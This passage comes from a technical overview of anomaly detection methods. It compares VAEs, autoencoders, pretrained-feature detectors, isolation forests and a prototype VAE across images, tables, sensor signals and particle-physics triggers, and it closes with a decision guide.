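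Image preparation can matter as much as either. Xiao and colleagues had to enlarge small CIFAR-100 images to fit their pretrained network. The average AUROC was 0.807 with the crudest enlargement method and 0.926 with smooth bicubic enlargement. A larger network did not always help. Doubling the width of theirs lowered the AUROC to 0.872, which they attribute to estimating the distribution of 4,096 features from only 2,500 known images.

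A likelihood can therefore work on embeddings even when it fails on pixels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to weaker correlation between features, which they again measure by the ratio of intrinsic dimension to the number of features. For CIFAR-10, this ratio rises from 0.004 with pixels to 0.045 with embeddings, which is still far below the ratios of some ordinary tabular datasets.

Their result for house numbers also suggests that correlation is only part of the explanation. The embeddings of SVHN images have a similar ratio, 0.035, yet the flow's AUROC on them was only 0.584. The six other deep detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.577, so the low score was not specific to the flow. The embeddings probably contain too little information about which digit an image shows for any detector to do well.

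Reconstruction can also work well on features from a pretrained network. *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv2 network as the encoder and trains only the decoder. For a related approach, *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports AUROCs above 0.98 with nearly every pretrained network tried on MVTec, a standard set of product defects. Much of the VAE's weakness on photographs may therefore come from comparing pixels.

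### Where reconstruction keeps an advantage

#### Tables and sensor signals

Reversed rankings are rare in tables, and pretrained features are seldom available for them. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared detectors on records from a bank's marketing campaigns, averaging 20 runs:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.731 |
| VAE | 0.685 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.659 |
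| Deep SVDD | 0.650 |
| Isolation forest | 0.617 |
| One-class SVM | 0.607 |

Local outlier factor compares the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. Both reconstruction methods beat these two detectors here, but the plain autoencoder beat the VAE.

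The advantage is not general. On 19 tabular datasets from Béthune and colleagues, the isolation forest had the best average rank of 15 methods, 4.5. PCA, the linear form of reconstruction, was next among the methods shown, at 5.7, and Deep SVDD was at 11.2. The training data in those tests included unlabelled anomalies, a setting in which *FlexTab* (2026) found essentially no statistical difference between methods. When Kim and colleagues trained on normal records only, PCA averaged 0.772 over 47 datasets, behind the isolation forest at 0.801 and well behind their flow. A VAE for tabular data should therefore have to beat an isolation forest, PCA and a simple flow, all of which are easier to set up than a deep model for photographs.

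For signals from several sensors, *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) ranked a plain fully connected autoencoder second among the methods it tested. It did better than OmniAnomaly, which combines a VAE with a recurrent network and scores each stretch of signal by the likelihood of its reconstruction. The paper attributes OmniAnomaly's weaker result partly to its fixed scoring rule. In *Surprised by Attention* (2026), OmniAnomaly also trailed the attention-based detector that the paper introduces, with an average PR-AUC of 0.372 compared with 0.437 over 180 time series. Results varied greatly between series, with a standard deviation of 0.341 for OmniAnomaly, so the average is a poor guide to performance on any one machine.

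#### Locating a defect

A VAE's reconstruction gives an error for every pixel, so an inspector can see where a scratch is, whereas Deep SVDD in its basic form gives only one anomaly score per image.

Feature-based detectors can also produce a map if they score an image in patches. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A frozen DINOv2 network computes a feature vector for each patch of a few normal images, and the program stores all of these vectors. Each patch $p$ of a test image then gets the score

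$$\min_{m}\ \big(1 - \cos(p, m)\big),$$

where $m$ runs over the stored vectors. A patch that closely resembles any stored one scores near 0.

A map of DINOv2 patch scores is coarse because each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives only 256 scores. A pixel-level reconstruction can in principle show finer detail, but it also gives high error at every edge the decoder blurs. Reconstruction is most useful for making these maps when no pretrained network suits the images, or when the decoder reconstructs features instead of pixels.

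#### Very little time or memory

A small VAE can run where a large pretrained network cannot. *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024) describes a trigger design that scores a collision in 80 nanoseconds and uses less than 3 percent of one chip's logic, partly by leaving out the decoder. The newer version of the CMS trigger works within similar limits, so even a reconstruction score can be fast enough.

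CMS runs a second anomaly trigger, CICADA, whose autoencoder is too large for the hardware. According to Gandrakota, a much smaller network learns to predict the autoencoder's error directly from the 252 energy readings of a collision. The trigger then needs only the small network. An engineer could do the same with a VAE whose score is good but too slow to compute.

By comparison, Xiao and colleagues' method enlarges each CIFAR-10 image to 49 times its original number of pixels before passing it through a 50-layer network. Nearest-neighbour methods and KDE must also compare each input with the stored examples, which takes more time and memory as their number grows.

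#### No suitable pretrained features

The SVHN result shows what can happen when pretrained features do not fit the task. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to extend beyond images, because it needs a network trained on a large reference collection. There may be no such network for radar echoes or motor vibrations.

Contrastive learning on the known class is an alternative to a VAE, but it requires alterations that leave an input's meaning unchanged. A cropped photograph of a truck usually still shows a truck, but there may be no equivalent alteration for a radar echo or a bank record. A VAE does not need such alterations, and it can also outperform some other one-class detectors on simple images. In Béthune and colleagues' table, the VAE averages 0.970 on MNIST, compared with 0.948 for Deep SVDD, 0.923 for an isolation forest and 0.913 for a one-class SVM.

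### A VAE with prototypes and a perceptual error

The prototype VAE of Orglmeister and colleagues combines reconstruction with distances between features. It needs class labels, so it is not strictly a one-class detector. Each known class has a prototype, a learned point in the latent space. If $d_k$ is the distance from an image's code to the prototype of class $k$, the model assigns that class a probability proportional to

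$$e^{-(d_k/2)^2}.$$

This pulls codes towards the right prototype, but only weakly once they are close to it. The codes of different images therefore stay distinct enough for the decoder to reconstruct each image.

The novelty score is the larger of two quantities, which the program first puts on a common scale using held-out known images. One is LPIPS, the perceptual error between the image and its reconstruction. The other is the distance to the nearest prototype divided by the sum of the distances to all prototypes. With two classes, distances of 1 and 9 give a ratio of 0.1, while distances of 5 and 5 give 0.5, which suggests that the image belongs to neither class.

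Orglmeister and colleagues tested the model on OpenOOD, a collection of standard tests. The last column gives the highest AUROC among the other methods in their table:

| Known data | Unseen data | Prototype VAE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six MNIST digits | Other digits | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | Other CIFAR-10 classes | 0.766 | 0.909 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 0.690 | 0.834 |
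| CIFAR-10 | Similar datasets | 0.800 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar datasets | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | Similar datasets | 0.696 | 0.808 |
| ImageNet | Dissimilar datasets | 0.801 | 0.980 |

On OpenOOD, the approach outperforms previous methods only for MNIST, despite the broader claim in the abstract. The model also classified 48.8 percent of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1 percent for several other methods.

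It did better on a private railway dataset from a camera on a commuter train. The known classes were people and trains, with more than 8,000 images of each, and the unseen images were 5,001 false detections that showed neither. The AUROC was 0.879 with the distance ratio and 0.888 with the model's highest class probability instead. The team reports that only PixMix, which trains a classifier on images mixed with fractal patterns, performed comparably. The team had also given LPIPS 100 times its usual weight because this improved detection, but an engineer without unseen examples could not check that choice.

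The team attributes the good result to the images being uniform: they show people and trains from the same angles, with little change in weather or lighting. The same explanation fits MNIST. Reconstruction seems to work best when the known class varies little, whether or not the model also uses prototypes.

### A short decision guide

The choice depends on the type of data and on how closely the expected unseen classes resemble the known one:

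| Data | Unseen classes clearly different | Unseen classes similar to the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Pretrained self-supervised features with Mahalanobis distance | The same, tested on the most similar class; add negatives if available |
| Simple or very uniform images | VAE, with a check for blurred and plain inputs | Compare a VAE with contrastive features; add negatives if available |
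| Specialised images without suitable pretrained features | VAE or autoencoder | Self-supervised features learned from the known class |
| Products with small defects | Patch features with nearest neighbours | Patch features, or a decoder that reconstructs features |
| Tables | Isolation forest or PCA | Simple flow, compared with an autoencoder |
| Sensor signals | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder compared with a newer time-series model |
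| Any data, with a limit of microseconds | Small VAE, or a small network that imitates a larger detector | The same, with a slower second check on rejected inputs |

Similarity matters most for photographs. When Sohn and colleagues tested cats against dogs, features from a denoising autoencoder scored only 0.573, while contrastive features scored 0.896. Xiao and colleagues' pretrained features scored 0.948.

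Contaminated training data can also affect the choice. In a two-stage method, only the second stage needs clean examples. Sohn and colleagues tried this with as few as 50 clean images and found that contrastive learning in the first stage could even benefit from the unlabelled outliers.

Béthune and colleagues train a detector whose score is guaranteed to change by no more than the size of any alteration to the input. A VAE lacks this guarantee, which matters if someone may alter inputs on purpose. The detector's average AUROC on MNIST is 0.955, and it provably stays at 0.784 or above under any alteration with a length of up to 0.14, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the average is only 0.574 even without an attack.

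A VAE is a reasonable choice for the detector of 4s if the unseen inputs are mostly shoes and other clothing, provided the engineer checks for reversed scores. If the unseen inputs are mostly 9s, examples are easy to collect, and an ordinary classifier trained on 4s and 9s would be simpler. The engineer could then keep the VAE to reject inputs that are neither.
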